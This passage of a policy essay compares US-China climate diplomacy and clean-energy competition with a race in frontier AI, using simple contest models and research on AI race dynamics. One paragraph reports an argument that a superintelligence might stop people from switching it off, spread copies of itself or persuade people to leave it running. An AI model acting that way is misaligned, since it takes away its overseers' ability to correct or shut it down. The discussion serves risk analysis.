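Talks most clearly changed China's behavior on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners that can warm the planet thousands of times as much as the same weight of CO2. China, the largest producer, had resisted a treaty to limit them. In June 2013 Obama and Xi agreed to work together on phasing them down, and in 2016 nearly 200 countries adopted binding schedules in an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. China might have cut HFCs eventually, but it had little reason to do so early and alone.

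### Methane and the break over Taiwan

At the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, the two governments issued a joint declaration that surprised many observers. China, whose climate targets had until then concerned CO2, said it would write a national plan on methane. Methane traps about 80 times as much heat as CO2 over twenty years, and in China it comes mainly from coal mines, rice fields and livestock.

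Nine months later Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. In response, Beijing suspended high-level cooperation in eight areas, including climate change. Biden signed the IRA eleven days after the suspension, and China more than doubled its annual solar installations in 2023. Neither country's largest climate effort seems to have depended on the talks. Leung and colleagues link the break to the two governments' failure to strengthen their pledges in 2022, but only 26 of 193 countries strengthened theirs that year, and most of the others had no such dispute.

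Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks in November 2022. China published its methane plan a year later, a week before the two governments released the joint Sunnylands statement, named after the Californian estate where their envoys had met. The timing suggests that diplomacy sped up the plan, but diplomacy probably did not create China's interest in methane, because the country's five-year plan of March 2021 had already called for tighter control of the gas.

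The methane plan included goals for capturing gas from coal mines and reusing manure but no target for total emissions. China also stayed out of the Global Methane Pledge, in which more than 150 countries promised to cut the world's methane emissions by 30 percent between 2020 and 2030. Gordon had predicted that producers and consumers of pork and rice would influence Chinese methane policy more than any deal between envoys. The weak plan fits his prediction, though coal companies had at least as much reason to resist a strict one.

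In the Sunnylands statement, both countries promised that their 2035 climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases. They also backed efforts to triple the world's renewable-energy capacity by 2030, a goal the G20 group of large economies had endorsed that September. China kept its promise on greenhouse gases in September 2025, when Xi announced a cut of 7 to 10 percent from peak emissions by 2035, its first target to cover all of them. By then Trump was back in office, and Beijing could expect no American concession in return. The talks may have had a lasting effect, or China may have intended to set such a target anyway. The American target, a cut of 61 to 66 percent by 2035, did not outlast the Biden administration.

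### The American withdrawals

Trump ordered a second exit from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a formal notice to the other members, dates the US notification to 27 January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later. On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the UN's climate science panel and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty underlying the Paris Agreement, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The United States will leave the convention on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). No other country has announced that it would leave.

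Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the organisations wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty, as WTOP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reports. Those are objections to international bodies in general. A government that mainly wanted to beat China at clean energy would have had a reason to stay and influence the rules, an argument made by Manish Bapna of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and quoted by Sengupta, in *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?*

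The three breaks in the talks also had different causes.

| Break | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | Trump's decision to leave the Paris Agreement, then a trade war | Until early 2021 |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | About three months |
| From January 2025 | Trump's return to office | Continuing |

Only the shortest break in cooperation was clearly caused by rivalry. The two long breaks followed American elections won by a candidate who opposed climate policy itself, although the trade war deepened the first. From 2021 to 2024 the two governments cooperated while competing, and although rivalry made that cooperation fragile, it ended because the American president changed.

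In *The Tragedy of Green Politics*, Rozga (2026) blames rivalry for more of the damage. He argues that the spread of Chinese clean technology threatens the influence the United States has as the largest producer of oil and gas, so Washington now presses its partners to buy its fuel. Indonesia, for example, agreed to spend $15 billion a year on American oil and gas in return for lower tariffs. If he is right, the two countries, which used to compete over who makes solar panels, now compete over whether other countries buy solar panels or gas. American gas companies would want foreign customers even if China made no solar panels, but fear of depending on China probably makes their gas easier to sell.

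### What the breakdown cost

Little of the shortfall in U.S. climate funding comes from rivalry with China. The Trump administration cancelled $4 billion that the United States had pledged to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in poorer countries. Even in 2022, when the two governments talked for most of the year, Congress approved far less climate finance than Biden had promised. The United States also stopped paying its share of the UNFCCC's core budget, about 22 percent, but the philanthropist Michael Bloomberg and other donors have promised to cover the gap.

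The loss of shared information may matter more. The United States failed to report its emissions to the UN in 2025. Robbie Andrew of CICERO, a Norwegian climate institute, told Carbon Brief that outside researchers can estimate American CO2 emissions closely as long as the government keeps publishing energy data. Other greenhouse gases, such as methane, are far harder to estimate, so the gap in the data is likely to be widest for them.

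Even Gordon thinks cooperation on common standards is increasingly necessary. A tax on the carbon in imported steel works only if both sides accept the same way of counting that carbon, and buyers of "green" hydrogen need to agree on what the term means. But cooperation had not gone very far before relations soured. The two countries worked together on standards for electric cars and charging plugs but still use different plugs.

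The loss of trust is the hardest to measure. Lewis told the Wilson Center that working-level officials stall when their leaders don't signal that climate cooperation matters. Companies are affected too. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, stopped an effort to attract a Ford battery plant because of its links to Chinese firms and technology. If business deals did more for clean technology than official research did, barriers to those deals may be the greatest harm rivalry has done to cooperation.

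American pressure has also weakened at least one agreement among other countries. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened governments and negotiators with tariffs and visa restrictions if they backed a plan to cut emissions from shipping. The International Maritime Organization, the UN body that regulates shipping, then delayed the plan.

### Climate talks without the United States

In June 2026, China, the European Union and Canada hosted climate talks in Brussels without the United States, according to the Thai news site RYT9. China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said there that the absence of some countries would not stop or slow the process.

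The annual UN climate conference, COP31, opened in Antalya, Türkiye, on 9 November 2026 and ended on 22 November, two days late, without an overall agreement. Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* calls it the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009. The proposed "Antalya pact" did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to move away from them. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia opposed any explicit mention. The European Union, Britain and several countries threatened by rising seas rejected a text without one.

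Both sides of the dispute at COP31 claimed to speak for most countries. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group for blocking the language on fossil fuels. Writing for the advocacy organisation Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) reply in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that many developing countries would have accepted the pact and that the EU caused its collapse. They also complain that rich countries resisted progress on finance.

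Delegates did adopt separate decisions, including one on helping workers and communities through the energy transition. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries signed a pledge to meet 35 percent of the world's final energy demand with electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). But the collapse of the talks left countries without a joint call for faster action on methane, Mail & Guardian reports in *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

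China did not take over the American role. Its delegation held more than 50 meetings to bring positions closer, according to Crónica's *China lamenta el fracaso de la COP31* (2026). But diplomats quoted in AsiaOne's *Why China is unwilling to be the world's next climate leader* (2026) said it resisted specific targets for phasing out fossil fuels, as it has in the past. Beijing has also decided not to host the 2028 conference. Hosting would bring pressure to give more money to poorer countries and to set stricter targets, which groups tied to the coal industry oppose. A person familiar with the government's thinking said it already considered itself a leader in renewable technology and saw no need for the conference.

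China pushed hardest on trade, seeking language that supported the free flow of clean technology. A European diplomat called this China's main request in its talks with the EU. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that China, Brazil, India and South Africa also attacked carbon border taxes as protectionism. With the United States gone, Europe and China still disagreed about trade.

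An American presence might have helped. Sue Biniaz, a former US negotiator who helped write the Paris Agreement, told Carbon Brief in January that the United States had often acted as a broker and that other countries might find agreement harder without it. The Antalya talks fit her warning but are weak evidence for it, because the Copenhagen conference failed with Obama in attendance and governments reached an overall agreement in Brazil in 2025 without an American delegation. Negotiators sent by Trump would also have been unlikely to press Saudi Arabia to accept a sentence about fossil fuels. The talks lacked an American government that wanted a deal and could persuade China to join it, as in 2014.

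At a press conference in Antalya, House Democrats said their party's gains in the midterm elections could make it possible for the United States to rejoin the Paris Agreement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). One of them, Yassamin Ansari, thought a broader American return would have to wait for a Democratic president in 2029. In November 2027, negotiators will meet in Ethiopia to take up the unfinished items on cutting emissions and writing national pledges, eight months after the United States is due to leave the convention.

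## Why a race can lower risk in clean energy and raise it in frontier AI

Chinese solar panels cut emissions even while climate talks between Washington and Beijing were broken off. Competition in frontier AI has no similar benefit if, as many researchers fear, the work that puts a country ahead also makes a catastrophe more likely. A simple model of a contest shows how much this difference matters.

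### Two contests with opposite results

The model is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates. Two states, A and B, compete for a prize worth V, such as a world market, and divide it in proportion to their effort. A state pays c for each unit of effort it makes. Because the risk is shared, each unit also changes the harm to each state by h.

In clean energy, effort lowers the harm. If A makes effort a and B makes effort b, A ends up with

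V × a / (a + b) − c × a + h × (a + b).

The first term is A's share of the prize, the next is the cost of its effort, and the last is the harm that the two efforts together spare it. If A adds a little effort, it pays c and saves h for each unit, and it also takes some of the prize from B. When both states make the same effort e, A's share grows by e/(2e)², or 1/(4e), for each extra unit. A therefore keeps adding effort until

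V / (4e) = c − h, which gives e = V / (4(c − h)).

B does the same. The formula requires h to be smaller than c, since otherwise each state would act without any prize.

If effort raises the harm instead, as pessimists expect of AI, h adds to c, and each state stops at e = V / (4(c + h)). The table uses V = 100, c = 1 and h = 0.6.

| | Clean energy: effort lowers harm | AI: effort raises harm |
|---|---|---|
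| Effort by each state | 62.5 | 15.6 |
| Cost to both states together | 125 | 31.25 |
| Change in harm to both together | 150 less | 37.5 more |
| Joint result of rivalry | Gain of 25 | Loss of 68.75 |

The joint result leaves out the prize because two equal states get 50 each whether or not they compete. Rivalry changes only what they spend and how much harm they suffer.

Without a prize, both states would free-ride on clean energy, since a unit of effort costs 1 and saves the state that makes it only 0.6. They would also do nothing in the AI case, but there that is the best outcome. With a prize, the danger of AI leads each state to make less than the 25 units of effort it would make if AI were harmless, but each still makes some because it ignores the harm it does to the other.

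A race that lowers the risk can still waste money. It is worthwhile only if each unit of effort saves the two states together more than it costs, which means 2h must exceed c. With h at 0.4, the clean-energy race would still reduce the harm but leave the states 16.7 worse off in total. The effect on harm also depends on how states compete. Building a solar factory usually lowers the harm, while a tariff on a rival's cheap panels can raise it.

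The AI case leaves out AI's own benefits, such as new medicines. The loss of 68.75 follows from assuming that AI effort does both states more harm than good, so it can't be used to judge the technology as a whole.

### Models of an AI race

Researchers who model AI races mostly ask why developers would neglect safety when a disaster would hurt them too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − m if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, where m is the level of enmity. At m = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

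If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses

s = μ / (m × n),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. A team that gives up a little safety becomes more likely to win, which matters more to it the more it hates losing. In return it accepts a greater risk of disaster, but only in the one race in n that it would have won anyway. With more rivals, that extra risk weighs less.

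The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, so dropping all safety raises a team's score as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity (m) | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capabilities | Risk if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Information about rivals adds to the danger because the most capable team can see how close its nearest rival is. It sets its safety level in proportion to its lead, so it takes little care when the lead is narrow.

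*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model in terms of companies and notes that, averaged over all possible capabilities, each has the same chance of winning. A company that does not yet know its own capability is therefore better off the safer all of them are. But it still gains by being slightly less safe than the others, which makes safety a collective-action problem.

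Other models spread the race over many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay more and move more slowly than careless ones. Any setback hits only the careless developer, so the model fits a faulty product better than a disaster that ruins everyone. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams split a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed, much like the two states above, but a careless team earns nothing if its carelessness is discovered.

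Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested such a race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, paired participants chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 80 percent higher after the opponent had made one, and people who had fallen behind tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned to test this second effect, which was statistically significant in only some of their analyses. An unsafe move also endangered only the person who made it, so the experiment is weak evidence about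 governments that face a common catastrophe.

Enough danger can stop a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once either company's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. The companies race when that danger is low and hold back when it is high, because racing is then no longer stable. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each company expects of the other. In the two-state contest, by contrast, no level of danger stops the race, because a state can win nearly the whole prize with a little effort if its rival hardly tries.

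Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons labs race: each bears only part of the risk it creates, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when three labs race, and a common rule would extend it to 69 months.

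| Three labs | Share of computing power spent on making AI more capable | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | 57% |
| All compete, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| All follow the common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75 percent is an assumption Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore cannot show how dangerous AI is or that competition explains its present pace. It is more useful for comparing policies. In the model, one cautious lab achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

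In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue, without equations, that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would carry three risks: a country could lose the race, the race could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. A country can also lose a race over solar panels, but the winner then gains much of what the loser loses. Losing control of AI matters most for the sign of h because it would harm the winner too.

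### How the two races differ

When China came to dominate solar manufacturing, its rivals lost factories but kept their independence. Some experts expect the winner in AI to gain far more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage keeps growing until the leader can build weapons that no rival can resist. Such winner-take-all stakes raise V and make even a small lead valuable. Suppose the two states divide the prize in proportion to the *square* of their efforts. Each then makes twice the effort, so the clean-energy gain doubles to 50 and the AI loss doubles to 137.5. In the AI race, each state is now 68.75 worse off than if neither had raced, yet it would gain nothing by dropping out alone. Winner-take-all stakes therefore magnify a race's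 benefit or harm without changing the sign of h.

Secrecy is also easier in AI. A solar company has to sell its panels to earn money from them, and customs officials count them when they cross a border. An AI company can use a new model internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh find that such a lag makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that abandons it can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once. Learning that a rival is close can tempt those teams to lower it, and they have no chance to respond to each other later. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, so each can hold back while it sees the other doing the same. Rivals who watch each other for years are more like those companies,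 so secrecy makes their race more dangerous.

Governments can reverse most mistakes in clean energy. Germany lost money on the battery plant at Heide, but it can try again elsewhere. Losing control of a superintelligence might leave no second chance. Rendall and colleagues argue that such a system would have reasons to stop people from switching it off, and could spread copies of itself or persuade people to leave it running. They don't treat this as certain, citing a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. If the harm would be permanent, states can't learn the sign of h by racing for a while and then changing course.

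Solar panels have little military value, although weapons makers need some of the same minerals as wind-turbine makers. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A government might also fear that a rival could use AI to find and destroy its nuclear submarines and missile launchers, leaving it unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this, but even a mistaken fear could make governments quicker to strike. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, but they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. AI's military uses increase both the value of winning the race and the harm it could do, because each country's progress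 threatens the other even if people keep control of the AI.

Solar panels became cheap over decades, which left time for lawsuits, tariffs and changes of policy, but in Gan's 18-month scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Speed can also undermine an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of computer chips keep growing, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up. In one example, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it cheated at the start of the pause, but under six months if it cheated two years later. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months. These dates depend on assumed national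 payoffs. The problem hardly arises with climate change, because a country gains no decisive lead by secretly burning more coal for six months.

The loser of a clean-energy race can usually use what the winner makes. An American with a Chinese solar panel gets the same electricity as a Chinese owner would, though tariffs may raise the price. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that AI is similar. One person's use of a model does not stop another from using it, and anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases, although OpenAI has excluded Chinese users from its own. They compare AI to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each prefers to help if the others do. The comparison suits medical uses of AI better than military ones, where a country may want to get ahead even if its rival holds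 back.

Sharing AI can make a race safer or more dangerous. In Gan's model of competing labs, immediate publication of every finding would end the contest because nobody could get ahead. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. But that model leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. In Gan's two-country model, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's knowledge. Unlike a solar panel, a dangerous AI model can do harm in the hands of a careless owner.

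### When racing could make AI safer

One reply is that a careful country should race so that a careless one does not win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States needed a "healthy lead" and could later give up part of it to spend more time on safety. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. At full enmity, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the risk of disaster is 80 percent with a lead of 0.2 and 20 percent with a lead of 0.8. The sign of h can therefore change for the leader's effort, but not for the follower's. If the follower matches every step, the lead does not grow, and both countries reach dangerous AI sooner.

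The argument also requires the leader to slow down when needed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because they think it has shown little concern for whether people could control a superintelligence. They also question whether China would wait for the United States to win instead of attacking first. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, agrees that careful developers should win if they know how to make AI safe, but says that nobody knows how yet.

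In Gan's two-country model, a leader six months ahead can stop for a year before the follower catches up, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. But some rules that slow only the leader late in the process raise the worldwide risk, since both countries may then reach the most dangerous stage together.

Another reply is that slowing AI would mean lost lives and lower incomes. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI could bring rapid growth, reduce scarcity and help monitor arms-control agreements. In the two-state contest, these benefits affect h only if both countries enjoy them, because V already includes whatever the winner keeps. The table adds a shared benefit to the AI case and keeps the harm at 0.6.

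| Benefit to each state per unit of effort | Effort by each state | Joint result of rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6 | Loss of 68.75 |
| 0.6 | 25 | Loss of 50 |
| 1.1 | 50 | No gain or loss |
| 1.2 | 62.5 | Gain of 25 |

The sign of h changes once the benefit exceeds 0.6. Racing is worthwhile for the states only when the benefit exceeds 1.1, because it must also make up for their effort.

Going slower would only postpone most of these benefits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two equally advanced companies do better by advancing only as fast as safety research than by racing if the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the profit growth they give up. Suppose racing would raise their profits by 10 percent a year and safety research advances at half that speed. Holding back would reduce their growth by 5 percentage points a year, so it would be better for both if the yearly risk were above 5 percent.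 Profits don't account for the patients who would die waiting for a cure or the people a catastrophe would kill.

Slowing the race could even add to the danger. In Gan's model of competing labs, if safety knowledge does not improve with time, a slower race only exposes people to risky systems for longer. Racing then lowers the harm, and h changes sign even if AI brings no benefits. Anyone who wants to slow the race for safety therefore has to show that researchers would use the extra time well.

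AI may also turn out to be an ordinary technology. Alexander points out that nobody ruled the world by winning a race for electricity, cars or computers, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. A country two years behind would have slightly worse AI, unless progress suddenly became explosive. Amadori and colleagues describe a similar view, the replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over many human tasks but gives no country military dominance and does not wipe out humanity.

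If that view is right, the shared benefits of AI probably exceed the harm, and the sign of h is the same as in clean energy. But the prize is also smaller, because countries that fall behind can copy the leader. With a prize of 20 instead of 100, a race in which effort lowers the harm by 0.6 brings a joint gain of only 5. Alexander complains that some people dismiss the dangers on the grounds that AI is just another technology, yet insist that winning is vital. He leaves out the intermediate possibility that AI gives no country dominance but still helps terrorists make biological weapons. AI could then spread as easily as an ordinary technology, and each copy would add to the harm.

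Countries could also put effort into safety. Rendall and colleagues see a reason for countries to share safety techniques, because no government benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. There is a precedent in the United States telling the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Safety work reduces the harm to both countries, as cheap solar panels do, but it wins a country a larger share of the prize only if customers or governments reward safer AI. Without that reward, each country would still leave much of the work to the other.

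## What the clean energy case suggests for the politics of AI

American companies and officials have used the China argument mostly to speed up AI development, not to make it safer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on what she calls an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The votes on clean energy suggest that passing a policy takes more than invoking China.

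### Money, chips and regulation

Technology leaders have cited competition with China to argue for more government spending and policy changes on AI. In 2017 Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned about China's progress and recommended a fivefold increase in military spending on AI. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, citing it as a reason to build data centres faster, use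 more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data.

Officials have also used the argument to justify export controls. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, partly because some officials believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Trump's officials still wanted to beat China but disagreed about how. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, thought America would win if the world ran on American technology, so he preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips rather than on chips China made itself.

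In debates about AI regulation, people usually cite China as a reason to regulate less. In 2024 a website funded by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, citing other reasons, and signed a narrower law a year later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated this belief bluntly when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). Imperfectly aligned AI does not reliably do what people intend.

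### The case for staying ahead

Some of this is lobbying, but it also has a serious argument behind it. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Amodei has warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In 2024 he proposed that allied democracies develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips, then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for reform.

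History offers some support for the claim that America must win the AI race. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, points out that the Second World War would have ended differently if Nazi Germany had built the atomic bomb first. Coming second mattered less in the Cold War. Whether America must win therefore depends on how decisive AI turns out to be and how hostile America and China are to each other.

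The case against regulation is weaker because it describes Chinese AI poorly. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* claims that Chinese industries are faster and cheaper because they are lightly regulated. But according to Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers*, AI developers in China must register their models and test them for politically unacceptable answers, and some complain privately that this makes the models worse.

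Critics doubt that China is racing at all. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a race for decisive advantage is false but could come true if governments act on it. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage saying that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. Chinese policy documents partly support this view. Transformer found no mention of AGI in the government's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, and China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. But the five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, and several Chinese companies say they want to build it.

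The solar industry shows that a country can fall behind a competitor that is not trying to beat it, so China's lack of interest in a race should not reassure Americans too much. China built most of its solar factories for growth and exports, yet it came to make at least 80 percent of the world's solar panels, while producers in the United States and elsewhere lost ground.

A lead in AI can shrink quickly. Abiri notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures come from tests in 2024 and early 2025, and the gap may have widened since. Arbel and Tokson give an example of how such leads disappear. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and revealed little about its methods. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a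 comparable one. Competitors only had to see that the approach worked to know where to put their effort.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades, such as the lead in machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and practical manufacturing skill. Clean energy fits that explanation. American start-ups and German equipment makers could not keep their solar know-how from Chinese competitors, but China's lead in manufacturing has lasted. If AI follows the same pattern, America is more likely to stay ahead through its chip industry and power supply than by skipping safety tests on models that others will soon match.

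The main exception would be AI that improves itself, because a small lead could then grow quickly. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit that growth. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The clean-energy record cannot settle this disagreement because solar panels do not improve themselves.

### Votes for building and votes for restraint

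When Congress acted on clean energy, it paid companies to build things. It never put a general price on carbon, and in 2025 it created a credit for mining metallurgical coal. Rivalry with China suits this approach because new factories create constituents who defend them, which leaving coal in the ground does not. The same preference for building over restraint is more dangerous in AI if building faster raises the risk, as many researchers fear. Rivalry does win support for one kind of restraint, restrictions on China such as chip controls and tariffs.

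Yet appeals to competition with China fail more often than Sacks's remark suggests. They won no Republican votes for the Inflation Reduction Act. In May 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the bill that also cut the clean-energy tax credits. Supporters said that without the ban America would lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, after Republican governors and others objected. In both cases members of Congress cared more about something else, either loyalty to their party or the power of their states. Supporters of AI regulation may therefore do better by finding a reason that matters more to the people voting, without having to convince everyone that the race is a fiction.

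A harder problem is keeping a safety rule once it has become law. In 2025 the tax credits for battery and solar factories survived better than those for buyers of electric cars, and the credit for chip factories grew. People who had supported clean energy as competition with China had little reason to defend the parts that only cut emissions. The closest parallel in AI is Biden's executive order, which required companies to report basic safety information. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but kept the goal of beating China. DeepSeek had just released its reasoning model, and David Sacks said the model proved Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would do the same.

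This parallel is imperfect, since a president can revoke an executive order without Congress, and Trump had many reasons to undo Biden's policies. It still suggests that adding safety tests to a bill about China would not protect the tests for long. Like the factory credits, they would need organised support from businesses, such as companies that sell testing, insurers that rely on the results or developers that have already paid to comply.

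Opponents can also turn the argument round.

| Policy | China as a reason for it | China as a reason against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-energy tax credits | America should make its own panels and batteries | The credits pay for Chinese equipment |
| Chip export controls | China would have less computing power | China would develop its own chips |
| AI safety rules | Untested AI gives adversaries dangerous tools | Rules slow American companies down |

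In AI, the reversal now extends to safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, accused lawmakers like him of falling for Chinese propaganda. Republicans had similarly attacked wind and solar power as serving Beijing.

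Arbel and Tokson want to redefine American leadership as making AI that is safer and more reliable as well as more capable. That might attract people who would ignore an appeal to shared risk. But if beating China is the main reason for safety rules, any sign that Chinese companies are gaining by ignoring such rules becomes a reason to drop them.

### Whether controls provoke counter-controls

Few arguments about AI and China discuss clean energy at length, but some compare AI with it directly. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, lists American trade barriers against Chinese solar panels, batteries and electric cars alongside limits on technology exports. He thinks these measures failed to slow China, and that AI is repeating the cycle of American restrictions followed by Chinese progress. Phenomenal World (2025) similarly judges that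 chip controls were at least as likely to encourage Chinese innovation as to contain it.

Solar tariffs and chip controls are different kinds of barrier. A tariff on solar panels closes one market to Chinese factories but lets them sell everywhere else, while a chip control deprives Chinese AI companies of something they need. China's limits on rare earths are a closer precedent for chip controls. They stopped a Ford factory within weeks, but they also led Washington to guarantee an American mine a minimum price. Cutting off an essential input hurts quickly, but it gives the other country a strong reason to find a substitute. Whether the control works therefore depends on how long the substitute takes, and for advanced chips that could be many years. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese companies would be unwise to rely entirely on computing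 power because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. The controls therefore seem to have affected what those companies build.

The clearer lesson from clean energy is that trade restrictions can prompt retaliation. China's harshest mineral restrictions followed American trade measures, including limits on chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

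The latest case is less clear. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in America. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that the aim was to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. The United States had similarly extended its solar duties to other countries after Chinese manufacturers moved there. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the United States. Beijing evidently chooses whether to retaliate, and it may wait when it has a truce to protect. It can still let the ban return when the extension runs out in January.

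### A race to make AI safer

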